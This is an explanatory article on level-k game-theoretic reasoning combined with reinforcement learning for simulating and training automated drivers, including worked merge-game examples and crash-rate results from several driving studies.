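# Level-k reasoning and reinforcement learning for driving among other drivers

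## Driving as a game, and what a reasoning level is

Level-k reasoning is a model of how people choose when the result depends on what other people choose. It assumes that they think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 person follows a simple rule without considering anyone else's reasoning. A level-1 person makes the best reply to level-0 people, a level-2 person makes the best reply to level-1 people, and so on. Economists proposed the model in the 1990s to explain what people did in laboratory games. Engineers later combined it with reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They have used the combination to simulate human drivers and to train automated ones.

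A program that learns to drive needs traffic to practise in, and level-k reasoning can produce that traffic one level at a time. The program can also practise among drivers of several levels at once, or among drivers that are still learning themselves. Researchers don't yet know which method best prepares a car to share the road with people.

### A merge without a gap

When a broken-down vehicle blocks a lane in slow, dense city traffic, the car behind it has to merge into the next lane. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) simulates this situation with gaps of one to six metres between cars and a 40-second time limit. The simulation has no minimum-gap rule, because large enough gaps hardly ever appear and a car obeying the rule would never get in. The driver has to start moving over before there is a space and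 count on someone to make room.

Whether nosing into the space is a good idea depends on the driver just behind it. If that driver is willing to slow down, nosing in is right and waiting wastes time, but if the driver intends to close the gap, the same move ends in a collision. The cars' positions and speeds may be identical in both cases.

People manage this routinely. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) draws on a simulator experiment in which two human drivers at a time approached a merge point, each controlling only their own car's acceleration. Neither had the right of way, so they had to work out who would go first through the motion of the cars alone.

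Driving researchers call the car whose behaviour they are training or testing the ego vehicle. The simulated drivers around it are the traffic agents.

### Markov games, best responses and equilibrium

The usual formal description of such a situation is a Markov game. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) defines one for a forced merge on a highway. The game's state lists the position, speed and heading of every vehicle at a given moment. All drivers choose an action at the same time, here an acceleration and a steering angle. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and each driver receives their own reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

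A reward expresses a driver's goals as a number. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) add up four terms: a penalty when another car enters a safety zone around the vehicle, a bonus for speed, a bonus for a comfortable distance to the car in front, and a penalty for effort such as hard braking. The safety term has by far the largest weight. Rewards also add up over time, with later ones counting for somewhat less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a number just below 1.

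A policy is a rule that maps what a driver observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. A driver who follows policy π while everyone else follows the policies σ can expect a total reward of J(π, σ). This reward depends on σ because the same way of driving can score well in courteous traffic and badly among people who never give way. A best response to σ is a policy π that maximizes J(π, σ).

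In a Nash equilibrium, every driver's policy is a best response to the policies of all the others, so no driver gains by deviating alone. When the policies are not in equilibrium, at least one driver could gain by switching, and measures of exploitability are based on the size of that gain.

The textbook prediction of what everyone will do is an equilibrium. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) explains that this requires players to be rational and to hold correct beliefs about what the others will do. People can learn such beliefs from experience, but strangers meeting at a merge for the first time have to form them by reasoning alone, and each one's best choice depends on a choice the other has yet to make. Equilibrium is also hard to compute. *ReWAM* (2026), a driving model that learns from expert demonstrations, uses a finite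 level-k hierarchy because solving for a joint equilibrium would generally take too long for a car that must act in real time.

### What changes when the other drivers are frozen

Now suppose that every traffic agent keeps one fixed policy, whatever the ego vehicle does during training. The ego vehicle's problem becomes much simpler. Let P be the transition rule of the full game, a the ego vehicle's action and b the actions of everyone else. The chance of reaching the next state s′ from the state s is then

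T(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do and σ(b | s) is the probability that their frozen policies produce b. The other drivers have disappeared into the transition rule. If the driver behind the gap makes room seven times in ten in a given state, the ego vehicle can treat that figure exactly as it would treat the odds of skidding on a wet road.

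With the other drivers' policies fixed, the remaining driver faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the single-agent problem that most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to solve. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) state in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that, in any game where the other players are fixed, finding a best response reduces to solving a form of MDP, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. Bouton and colleagues apply the same reduction to driving: once all the other cars are fixed at level k, training a driver one level higher means solving an MDP.

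"Frozen" means that the driver's rule for reacting to traffic stays the same. The driver still brakes when somebody cuts in and speeds up on an open road.

Even after the reduction, the ego vehicle does not see everything. Li and colleagues give their drivers only rough categories, such as whether the car ahead is "close" or "far" and whether it is approaching, on the grounds that people cannot measure distances exactly. That makes the task a partially observable MDP, which is harder to solve but still has a single decision-maker.

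Yan and Liu object to treating surrounding vehicles as part of the environment. Those vehicles make their own decisions, possibly with policies that change, and a car trained without accounting for this may turn out reckless or too timid. Level-k training partly answers this objection. From level 1 upward, the frozen drivers behave strategically because their policies are themselves best responses to other drivers' policies. But they do not adapt to the ego vehicle, and if real drivers reason differently from them, the ego vehicle learns a best response to the wrong policies. If the traffic agents also learn during training, the transition rule is no longer fixed. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it causes many algorithms to lose their convergence guarantees.

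### How a program learns a best response

Much of the level-k work on driving uses Q-learning. Its central quantity, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The program tries an action, receives a reward r, lands in state s′ and corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

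The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate of Q and the old one, and α sets the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q in the current state.

A table with an entry for every possible traffic situation would be impossibly large. A deep Q-network (DQN) therefore replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q from a description of the scene. Albaba and Yildiz (2020) train highway drivers this way in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*. Their program stores past experiences and learns from random samples of them, so that it doesn't learn only from the most recent ones. It also uses a second copy of the network to compute its learning targets. It chooses actions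 at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher Q estimates, which gives the trained drivers some of the variability of human drivers.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common algorithm, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and it limits the size of each adjustment so that one unlucky batch of experience does not ruin the policy.

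Simulated traffic also needs some drivers that do not learn. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The car approaches a desired speed on an open road and brakes when the gap becomes too short for its speed.

### Where the levels came from

The idea of counting steps of reasoning got its best-known test in a number game. In Nagel (1995), *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, groups of 15 to 18 people each named a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to some fraction p of the group's average won about $13. Take p = 2/3. Somebody who picks without thinking about the others might choose anything, so the average of such choices is about 50. Call that level 0. The rest follows by repeated multiplication:

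- Level 1 expects an average of 50 and answers 2/3 of it, about 33.3.
- Level 2 expects everyone to say 33.3 and answers about 22.2.
- Level 3 expects 22.2 and answers about 14.8.

The sequence approaches zero as the reasoning continues, and everyone choosing zero is the game's only Nash equilibrium. In the first round of the sessions with p = 2/3, nobody chose zero, and the average choice was 36.7. Nearly half of the choices were near the numbers for levels 1 and 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or higher.

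The winning number was therefore about 25. A level-2 player was close to it, while a player who had reasoned all the way to equilibrium would have lost badly. Players do best when they think one step further than the others, rather than five. The same holds for a car, so a driving policy built on levels depends heavily on getting the other drivers' level right.

Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, reached a similar view from different games, in which each player chose among three options. They tested for five types of player with limited rationality, which differed in their beliefs about other people and in how well they chose given those beliefs. The data supported this scheme and rejected a type with fully rational expectations. Crawford and colleagues trace level-k models to both studies. From later experiments, they conclude that most people reason at level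 1 or 2, and perhaps some at level 3. Few people, if any, reason at level 0, which is mainly how level 1 players assume everyone else behaves.

All of this evidence is about how people play a game that is new to them. Nagel's subjects played for four rounds, and the numbers they chose fell toward zero as they saw the results. But their usual depth of reasoning, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. Most drivers have merged thousands of times, so we cannot assume that the laboratory figures apply to driving.

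Li and colleagues illustrate the levels with a car that comes upon an obstacle. A level-0 driver brakes hard without considering the car behind. A level-1 driver assumes that the driver behind is level 0, and so will also just brake and may not stop in time. The level-1 driver therefore changes lanes. A level-2 driver assumes that the other drivers are level 1 and acts accordingly.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

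It is odd for a level-3 player to be certain that everyone else is at level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, removed that certainty. Their step-k player believes that the others are spread over steps 0 to k−1, in the true relative proportions of those steps. The player's only error is to overlook anyone who reasons k or more steps. The model describes the proportions with a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts that is set by a single number, the average. An average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games.

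Level 1 is the same in both models, since only level 0 lies below it, but the models differ starting at level 2. If the average level is 1.5, a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy expects 40 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. In the guessing game, that player expects an average guess of 40 and answers about 26.7, while a level-2 player in strict level-k answers 22.2.

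Camerer and colleagues favor the cognitive-hierarchy model not only for its fit but also because its players' beliefs about the population become more accurate as k rises, while strict level-k players' beliefs become less accurate. Crawford and colleagues reply that this difference matters little because levels above 3 are so rare, and that the Poisson curve is sometimes too restrictive because it always puts some of the population at level 0.

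Driving papers do not always distinguish between the names. Bouton and colleagues call their method level-k, yet they train each new level among all the lower ones. The levels also serve different purposes. Economists want them to predict how people behave, while Lanctot and colleagues use the hierarchy to train policies that cope with a wide range of partners, so their levels need not resemble real people.

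### A merge game small enough to solve by hand

A simplified version of the merge has two cars, and each driver chooses once, at the same time, whether to Go or Yield. Each cell below gives driver A's payoff first and driver B's second.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

If both go they crash. If both yield they sit and wait for each other, which is a nuisance but far cheaper.

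In this example, a level-0 driver always goes. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar level-0 car, which plans its path as if all other vehicles were standing still. This amounts to assuming that everyone will give way to it. Each higher level chooses the action with the better payoff in the table against the level below. Against a driver who goes, the payoff is −10 for going and 0 for yielding, so level 1 yields. Against a driver who yields, the payoff is 1 for going and −1 for yielding, so level 2 goes. Level 3 then yields, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels.

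Each of these drivers does well against the level they expect. When a level-2 driver meets a level-1 driver, the level-2 driver goes first and the other gives way, and neither could have done better by choosing differently. Drivers do badly when they meet someone of their own level. Two level-1 drivers each expect the other to barge through, so both yield and they deadlock, getting −1 each. Two level-2 drivers each expect the other to give way, so both go and they crash. Each driver in that crash chose the best response to a level-1 driver, but the other driver was level-2.

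The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, where neither driver randomises. Either A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Drivers who follow the same deterministic policy can never reach either pure equilibrium, because both require the two cars to do different things. A right-of-way rule solves this problem by distinguishing between the drivers, but the participants in the merging experiment had no such rule.

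A population of mixed levels does better at this, up to a point. Crawford and colleagues analyze a similar economic game, in which two firms each decide whether to enter a market with room for one. If a share v of players enters, the probability that exactly one player in a random pair enters is 2v(1 − v), which is at most one half. They count this as a success for level-k thinking because the probability can be higher than in the mixed equilibrium. In their game, however, a clash is no worse than mutual hesitation. With the merge payoffs, drivers in a population split evenly between level 1 and level 2 crash in a quarter of their meetings and average −2.5, which is worse than the −1 averaged by a population of only hesitant level-1 drivers.

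Going is the better choice only if the chance that the other driver goes is below one in six. In the cognitive-hierarchy model, a level-2 driver who believes 40 percent of the others are level 0 expects −3.4 from going and −0.6 from yielding, and so yields, whereas a strict level-2 driver goes at the same merge. Which choice is better depends on how many drivers on the road will go regardless of what others do.

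The levels also depend on how the level-0 driver behaves. If that driver always yields instead of always going, every higher level's choice reverses, so level 1 goes, level 2 yields and level 3 goes. Researchers have started from different level-0 drivers. Tian and colleagues use an aggressive car, while Li and colleagues use a driver that keeps its lane and speed and brakes only for the car in front. Bouton and colleagues use an extended IDM whose willingness to yield varies from driver to driver. Level-2 drivers from different studies may therefore behave in opposite ways in the same situation.

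## Training each level against drivers fixed at the level below

In the two-car merge, a driver can find the best response by comparing two payoffs. On a highway with a hundred cars, each making a long series of decisions, there are too many payoffs to write down, so researchers use reinforcement learning to search for the best response. In fixed-level training, they fill a simulated road with drivers that all follow one frozen policy and train a single car among them. Copies of the trained car then become the traffic for the next round. The developers of this procedure mostly wanted realistic simulated human drivers for testing automated cars, and not all of their arguments apply to training the automated car itself.

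### From pilots to highway drivers

The method came to driving from aviation. *Act to Reason* (2021), a later driving study, traces it to "semi network-form games", a framework that Lee and Wolpert used to model pilots whose aircraft come too close in mid-air. The framework represents chance with Bayesian networks, diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. It models the pilots' expectations of each other with game theory and their long sequences of decisions with reinforcement learning.

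*Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2019) explains why simulations needed a better model of pilots. They usually assumed that pilots behave ideally, but only 13 percent of pilots' reactions agreed with the model behind a standard collision-avoidance system. In 2016 Musavi and colleagues simulated 180 pilots who shared their airspace with an unmanned aircraft. Each pilot could fly straight or turn 45 degrees to either side, and each reasoned at a fixed level. By then the pilot models no longer used Bayesian networks, because the learning algorithm itself produced probabilistic policies.

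Li and colleagues applied the approach to a three-lane highway in the same year. Their driver observes the distance and relative motion of five nearby cars, along with its own lane. Each of these eleven observations has three possible values, which gives 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations, few enough to store in a table. For each combination, the program estimated the value of seven actions and repeatedly shifted a little probability toward the action with the highest estimate. Jaakkola and colleagues had designed this algorithm for learners that see only part of their surroundings. It converges at least to a local maximum of the average reward, which is a policy that no small change would improve.

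Some combinations rarely came up in training, and for those Li and colleagues used the level-0 rule. Their level-2 driver therefore still follows the level-0 rule in these rare situations, which matters if they are the dangerous ones. They stopped at level 2 because people in experiments rarely reason further.

### One level at a time

Albaba and Yildiz published the clearest version of the procedure in 2020, using a deep Q-network (DQN) in place of the table. It goes as follows.

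1. **Write the level-0 rule.** The driver brakes hard if the car in front is close and getting closer. It brakes gently if that car is close but keeping its distance, or at a medium distance and getting closer. It accelerates if the car in front is far away, or at a medium distance and pulling ahead. Otherwise it holds its speed. It never changes lanes.
2. **Fill the road.** Put 125 level-0 cars and the ego vehicle at random places on a five-lane circular road 600 metres long.
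3. **Train the ego vehicle.** Start it with a policy that gives every action the same probability, and let the DQN improve that policy while the other 125 cars keep to their rule.
4. **Freeze the result.** The trained policy is level 1, and it no longer changes.
5. **Refill the road and repeat.** Replace all 125 cars with copies of the level-1 driver and train a new ego vehicle from scratch to get level 2. Level-2 traffic then produces level 3, where Albaba and Yildiz stop.

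The numbers come partly from a recording of traffic on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. "Close" means less than 11 metres and "far" more than 27, because about half of the recorded gaps lay between those values. The traffic density also matches the recording. With 126 cars on five lanes, each car has about 24 metres of lane, including the five metres it occupies. For the middle half of the training, Albaba and Yildiz removed 25 cars so that the ego vehicle would also train in lighter traffic.

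The reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

- **Crash:** −1 for hitting another car or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.
- **Speed:** positive above about 27 miles per hour and negative below it, up to a limit of 55.
- **Headway:** −1, 0 or +1 when the car in front is close, at a medium distance or far away.
- **Effort:** 0 for holding speed, −0.25 for ordinary braking or acceleration, −0.5 for the hard versions and −1 for a lane change.

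Before weighting, a lane change carries the same effort penalty as four ordinary accelerations. The ego vehicle therefore changes lanes only when doing so should bring a benefit, such as more speed or a longer gap.

During training, the program picks action a with a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where Q(a) is the estimated value of the action and T is a "temperature" that falls from 50 to 1. If one action's estimate is 5 points higher than another's, the program is only about 10 percent more likely to choose it at the start, but almost 150 times more likely at the end. Some randomness remains even then. The trained driver is an approximate best response, and the next level trains against it, including its mistakes.

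Training one level takes 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps each, and a crash ends an episode early. This took about 20 hours on a single computer with a consumer graphics card.

### Why a table was no longer enough

Albaba and Yildiz let their driver see nine surrounding cars, including those two lanes away. Each car can be in any of nine conditions (three distances times three kinds of motion), and the driver can be in any of five lanes. That gives 9⁹ × 5 combinations, or about 1.94 billion, compared with at most 295,245 in earlier studies of this kind. A training run has at most 500,000 steps, so even if no combination recurred, the driver would meet only about one in 3,900, and a table with an entry for each combination would stay nearly all blank.

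A neural network gets around this because it gives similar estimates for similar situations, including ones it never encountered. *Predicting Human Behavior Using Static and Dynamic Models* (Albaba, 2021) describes a network that is small by current standards, with 19 inputs (the relative position and speed of nine cars, plus the lane), three hidden layers of 256, 256 and 128 units, and one output for each of the seven actions.

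Once a network does the estimating, the rough categories are no longer necessary either. Albaba and Yildiz trained a second set of drivers on exact distances and speeds. These drivers learned faster in about the same computing time and matched the drivers in recorded traffic more closely.

The other gain was in safety. Albaba and Yildiz tested each driver in traffic one level below its own, at eleven densities from 75 to 125 cars, with 100 runs of 100 seconds at each density. They report significantly fewer crashes than earlier models of this kind, and attribute this to the drivers' wider field of view. A driver who sees only the neighbouring lanes can move into one just as another car enters it from the far side. Li and colleagues had already found that this manoeuvre caused many of the dangerous encounters in their simulator. The explanation is plausible, but the learning algorithm changed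 along with the field of view, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Albaba and Yildiz also call the new crash rates realistic, citing a national average of two crashes per million miles. Their test is far too short to support that. At the top speed of 55 miles per hour, the tested car covers about 150 miles at each density and less than 1,700 miles over all eleven. A driver with the human crash rate would crash about once in 300 repetitions of the whole test. A driver who crashed a hundred times as often would still probably finish the test without a crash. The test can identify very bad drivers, apparently including the earlier models, but it can't show that a simulated driver is as safe as a person.

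### The case for freezing the traffic

The best argument for fixed-level training is that it avoids non-stationarity, since the traffic keeps the same policy throughout a run. The training curves look accordingly calm. In all of Albaba and Yildiz's runs, the average reward rose steadily and then levelled off. (Whether the policies settle down from one level to the next is a separate matter.)

Training time is also easy to predict. Three levels take three runs, or about 60 hours on the computer described above, and a fourth would add another 20. Methods that solve for everyone's choices together scale much worse. *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight cars with 15 possible actions each, which have about 2.5 billion joint actions at a single moment. In fixed-level training, an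 extra car is one more copy of a finished policy, which the computer only has to run.

This makes it possible to simulate traffic in which all the drivers respond to each other in a considered way. Simulators more commonly have one or two decision-makers, surrounded by cars with scripted behaviour. Li and colleagues showed that such simulators can miss safety problems. They tested two automated controllers, and no other car entered either one's safety zone when the traffic consisted of level-0 drivers. In a mix of 10 percent level-0, 60 percent level-1 and 30 percent level-2 drivers, with 20 cars on the road, one controller's safety zone was violated in 31.8 percent of the 200-second runs, though some of those violations may have been the other drivers' fault.

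Finally, a person can state what each policy means in a sentence, which helps explain its behavior. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the lane ahead of a level-2 car clears. A level-1 car would accelerate, but the level-2 car holds its speed because a car just ahead in the next lane might move over. Level-0 drivers never change lanes, so a level-1 driver never had to guard against lane changes in training, whereas a level-2 driver trained entirely among cars that make them. For the same reason, Li and colleagues found more safety-zone violations for level-2 cars in level-1 traffic than for level-1 cars in level-0 traffic. Because each level is tested in different traffic, a higher level does not necessarily have a safer record.

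These arguments are strongest when the aim is to imitate people. A level-k driver's belief about the others is often false. In their review, Albaba and Yildiz count this as a strength because people misjudge each other too, especially when they have no long history together. They add that the method is only for modelling, not for controlling physical vehicles. An automated car on a real road gains nothing from a false belief. Albaba also limits the method to short encounters, because people who interact for longer begin to adapt to one another and a driver with a frozen policy does not.

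### How much rests on level 0

As the merge game showed, the higher levels depend heavily on the level-0 driver. Albaba and Yildiz's review notes that level 0 is often called the "anchoring level" for this reason. Researchers have used level-0 drivers who act at random, repeat one action whatever happens, or follow a few sensible rules, and the level-1 driver learns something different from each.

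| Level-0 driver | What it does | What a level-1 driver can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chooses every action with equal probability | Keep away from everyone, since nobody reacts to anything |
| Constant action | Holds its speed and lane | Others are easy to predict but never make room |
| Braking rule (Li and colleagues) | Brakes for the car in front and otherwise holds its speed | The car behind will slow down for someone who cuts in |
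| Braking and accelerating rule (Albaba and Yildiz) | Also speeds up when there is space ahead | The car behind will slow down, but open gaps soon close |

The last column contains inferences from the rules rather than measurements, because both teams trained from a single level-0 rule.

Small details of the level-0 rule can affect level-1 training. Li and colleagues' level-0 driver can brake but has no instruction to accelerate, so their level-1 driver learns among cars that slow down, to as little as the simulator's minimum of 62 kilometres per hour, and never speed up again. *Hierarchical Reasoning Game Theory Based Approach for Evaluation and Testing*, by Li, Oyler and colleagues, used an earlier, simpler rule in which the level-0 driver braked only when the car in front was both close and approaching, and never braked hard.

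A random driver on a highway, choosing among seven actions, tries to change lanes in two of every seven decisions on average and brakes or accelerates hard in another two. Hardly anyone drives like that, so a best response to random drivers is of little use on a real road. But random drivers do change lanes, which drivers following either of the braking rules never do.

### A cautious level 0

Lin and colleagues raise a different objection, that random or naive level-0 drivers easily cause collisions and so make a poor foundation for anything safety-critical. For level 0, their program instead computes a conservative path for each car, assuming all other cars keep their current speed. A level-1 car plans around those paths, and a level-2 car plans around what it expects level-1 cars to do.

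This system chooses each move by Monte Carlo tree search as it runs, with no training phase or stored policy. At every time step, the program simulates sequences of a car's possible actions, looking up to nine steps ahead, and concentrates on the sequences that look promising. The car carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then the search starts again. The planner simplifies the problem in the same way as fixed-level training. Once the program has predicted the lower-level cars' actions, each remaining car has a single-agent problem to solve.

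Lin and colleagues tested the planner in simulation at an intersection without traffic lights. In one test, four cars arrived at the same distance from the centre and all turned left. In the other, four cars turned left and four went straight. They compared the planner with an ordinary tree search and with planners based on a Nash equilibrium and on a Stackelberg game, in which one driver moves first and the others respond.

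| Planner | Collision rate, four cars | Collision rate, eight cars | Cars that got through, eight cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k tree search | 0% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary tree search | 10.7% | 21.6% | 65.1% |
| Nash equilibrium | 14.1% | 35.2% | 53.1% |
| Stackelberg game | 18.2% | 47.8% | 34.7% |

The level-k planner was also the fastest, at about 61 milliseconds per decision with eight cars. These are good results, though the four-car statistics come from only ten trials.

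It is less clear that the safety comes from the cautious baseline. Lin and colleagues argue that each level inherits and strengthens the safety margins of the level below, so that safety emerges without explicit constraints. The merge game gives a reason to doubt this, because a level-0 driver that always yields there makes the level-1 driver go, which shows that a cautious level 0 can make the next level bolder.

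Their planner also has explicit constraints. It allows only plans in which no two cars overlap, and its tree search discards unsafe actions, about 70 percent of the options, before evaluating them. Those exclusions could account for much of the perfect record. Running the same planner with a random level 0 would show how much the baseline adds, but Lin and colleagues compare their planner only with other planners. They did vary how far ahead it looks. In the four-car test, near-collisions rose from 1.7 to 5.0 percent when it looked four steps ahead instead of nine.

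The planner can also assign each car a level, which a car in ordinary traffic could not do. It bases the level on how complicated the car's situation is, so two cars on a collision course can reason at different levels. In the merge game, the drivers who deadlocked or crashed were at the same level. Assigning levels works at an intersection where every car runs the same software and can see all the others. Human drivers already have their own habits of reasoning, and a car that meets them has to guess what those habits are.

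## Training against a mixture of levels, or choosing a level while driving

A driver trained against one level can do very badly among drivers of other levels. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yildiz measured this on a simulated highway on-ramp modelled on a stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained drivers of levels 1, 2 and 3 by the fixed-level procedure, then ran them in several kinds of traffic, including mixed traffic with random numbers of cars from levels 0 to 3. Each pairing of driver and traffic had 1,050 episodes, with between 4 and 28 cars on the road. The table gives the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle crashed.

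| Ego vehicle | Among cars one level below | Among cars of its own level | In mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level 2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |

Every driver crashes least among the cars it trained with. Albaba and Yildiz had already noted that a level-k driver may not respond well to any level except k−1, but the effect at level 1 is strikingly large. The figures in the middle column also make the drivers look safer than they typically were. At the end of each training run, Köprülü and Yildiz ran each of the last five saved versions of the driver among copies of itself and kept the one with the fewest accidents, so the level-1 driver that crashed in a fifth of its episodes was the best of five.

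In mixed traffic, the level-1 driver crashed 390 times, and in 350 of those crashes it ran into the car in front. This may be because it trained among level-0 cars, which merge from the ramp only if the cars around the gap are far away or at least four seconds from a collision with them. During training on the main road, it therefore rarely met a car squeezing in ahead of it, while cars of other levels probably do squeeze in. The level-1 driver handles level-0 cars well, and they make up about a quarter of mixed traffic, yet it crashes more often in mixed traffic than among level-1 cars alone. Either level-2 and level-3 cars are even harder for it than level-1 cars, or the mixture of levels itself makes driving harder.

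A higher reasoning level doesn't reliably help. In mixed traffic, the level-3 driver crashed 64 times and the level-2 driver 41 times. The level-2 driver may have done better because it trained among level-1 cars, which often crash into each other, and so had practice with erratic neighbours.

### Training among all the lower levels

One remedy is to train against more kinds of driver. For a merge in dense city traffic, Bouton and colleagues draw each traffic agent's level at random, with equal probability, from all the levels below the one in training. Odd levels learn to merge from the blocked bottom lane into the top lane, and even levels learn to drive along the top lane while others try to merge.

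- **Level 1** learns to merge among level-0 drivers.
- **Level 2** learns to keep its lane while level-0 and level-1 drivers occupy the bottom lane.
- **Level 3** learns to merge into a top lane of level-0 and level-2 drivers, with level-0 and level-1 drivers around it in the bottom lane.
- **Levels 4 and 5** repeat the two jobs among a wider range of drivers.

The level-0 driver fills both roles and appears in both lanes. It follows the extended IDM and a standard lane-change rule called MOBIL, and its probability of yielding to a car that edges into its path ranges from 0 to 1. Even the level-1 driver therefore trains among both considerate and inconsiderate drivers, though it can't see which is which because it observes only the positions and speeds of up to eight cars within 30 metres.

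Every half second, the learner chooses a target speed of 0, 3 or 5 metres per second and whether to change lanes. The IDM formula converts the target speed into an acceleration, so the car brakes for the vehicle ahead without having to learn to. Nothing comparable protects it when it moves sideways. The reward has four parts:

- **Collision:** −1.
- **Passing the blocked vehicle:** +1.
- **Being in the top lane:** +0.01 for a merging driver and nothing for a lane-keeping driver.
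- **Speed:** −0.001 for each metre per second above or below the desired speed.

Each level takes about an hour to train on a single processor. Bouton and colleagues then tested all five levels and the level-0 rule in traffic of every level, running 500 simulations for each combination. Here "level-5 traffic" means 50 cars of any level from 0 to 5. The three merging policies (levels 1, 3 and 5) succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in traffic of every level. Levels 3 and 5 did better than level 1 in higher-level traffic, even when it included levels they had not trained with. Level 5 was hardly better than level 3, so there seems to be little reason to train higher levels.

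Level 1 is ordinary reinforcement learning among rule-based drivers, so comparing it with level 3 is the main test of the method. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied traffic, because the level-3 driver starts from the level-1 driver's trained network to save time and so has also had more practice at merging. Training the level-1 driver for longer among level-0 cars would show how much the variety adds.

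None of the learned policies was safe, since all of them collided in more than 2 percent of simulations, though they had fewer collisions and time-outs than the level-0 rule. The reward may be partly responsible, because the penalty for a crash equals the reward for passing the blocked vehicle. Attempting to merge therefore has a higher expected reward than never getting past whenever the attempt is more likely to succeed than to end in a crash. In the two-car merge game, the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for going first. Bouton and colleagues chose their weights to keep total rewards in a range that suits the network. They suggest that a better reward or an emergency braking system could prevent some of the remaining collisions.

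### How mixing changes the levels

In the merge game, strict levels alternate between yielding and going, but mixing the levels evenly breaks this pattern. Level 2 now yields, as it did in the cognitive hierarchy, because half of the drivers it expects to meet are level 0, and those drivers go. Level 3 expects one driver in three to go, which is still above the one-in-six limit, so it also yields. Levels 4 and 5 yield for the same reason, level 6 is indifferent, and level 7 is the first above level 0 to go.

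Training against the mixture produced a single cautious policy that never crashes with drivers at any of the first five levels. But two drivers who both follow this policy deadlock, and a driver following it also hesitates in front of others who would have let it through. When the penalty for a crash is large, a small share of reckless drivers in the training traffic makes the learner cautious towards everyone. This problem should be milder in Bouton and colleagues' simulation, where the crash penalty is smaller relative to the reward for success and the merging and lane-keeping drivers have separate policies.

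The proportions in the mixture therefore matter, and equal shares are not an estimate of how people reason. With equal shares, one in five of the drivers around a level-5 learner is level 4, compared with about one in twenty in a cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps. *CHARMS* (2025), another driving model, includes the proportions explicitly, as each driver's beliefs about how common the lower levels are. An even mixture of all earlier policies is still attractive because responding to it closely resembles fictitious play.

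### Making the level the action

The other remedy in *Act to Reason* is to let the car change level as it drives. To make this "dynamic" driver, Köprülü and Yildiz kept their trained drivers of levels 1, 2 and 3 and trained another network to switch between them. Every half second, this network estimates how much reward would follow from driving at each level and chooses one with some randomness. The chosen level's own network then decides whether to brake, accelerate, hold speed or merge.

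In mixed traffic, the dynamic driver crashed 16 times (1.5 percent of episodes), compared with 41 times for the best fixed level. Thirteen of its crashes were with the car in front, three happened while merging, and none was with the barrier at the end of the ramp. Among copies of itself, it crashed in 1.2 percent of episodes.

The dynamic driver does this without recognising anybody's level. Its nine inputs describe only the current moment: the distance and relative speed of three neighbouring cars, its own speed and lane, and its distance from the end of the merging area. It therefore responds in the same way to a level-1 car and a level-2 car in the same position at the same speed. It learns which style of driving suits which situation. Köprülü and Yildiz left out any memory of the other cars because keeping track of each one would be impractical in heavy traffic.

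The comparison with the fixed-level drivers is not quite fair. The dynamic driver trained in a new random mixture of levels 0 to 3 each episode, and the mixed-traffic test used the same kind of mixture. Each fixed-level driver had trained with only one level. The dynamic driver's low crash rate could therefore come from switching between policies or from its training traffic. A driver that trained on the same mixture but controlled its own braking and acceleration would separate the two explanations, but the table has no such driver. The dynamic driver's 1.2 percent crash rate among copies of itself is more encouraging because it did not train among them, although all the copies' moves still come from the three policies it switches between.

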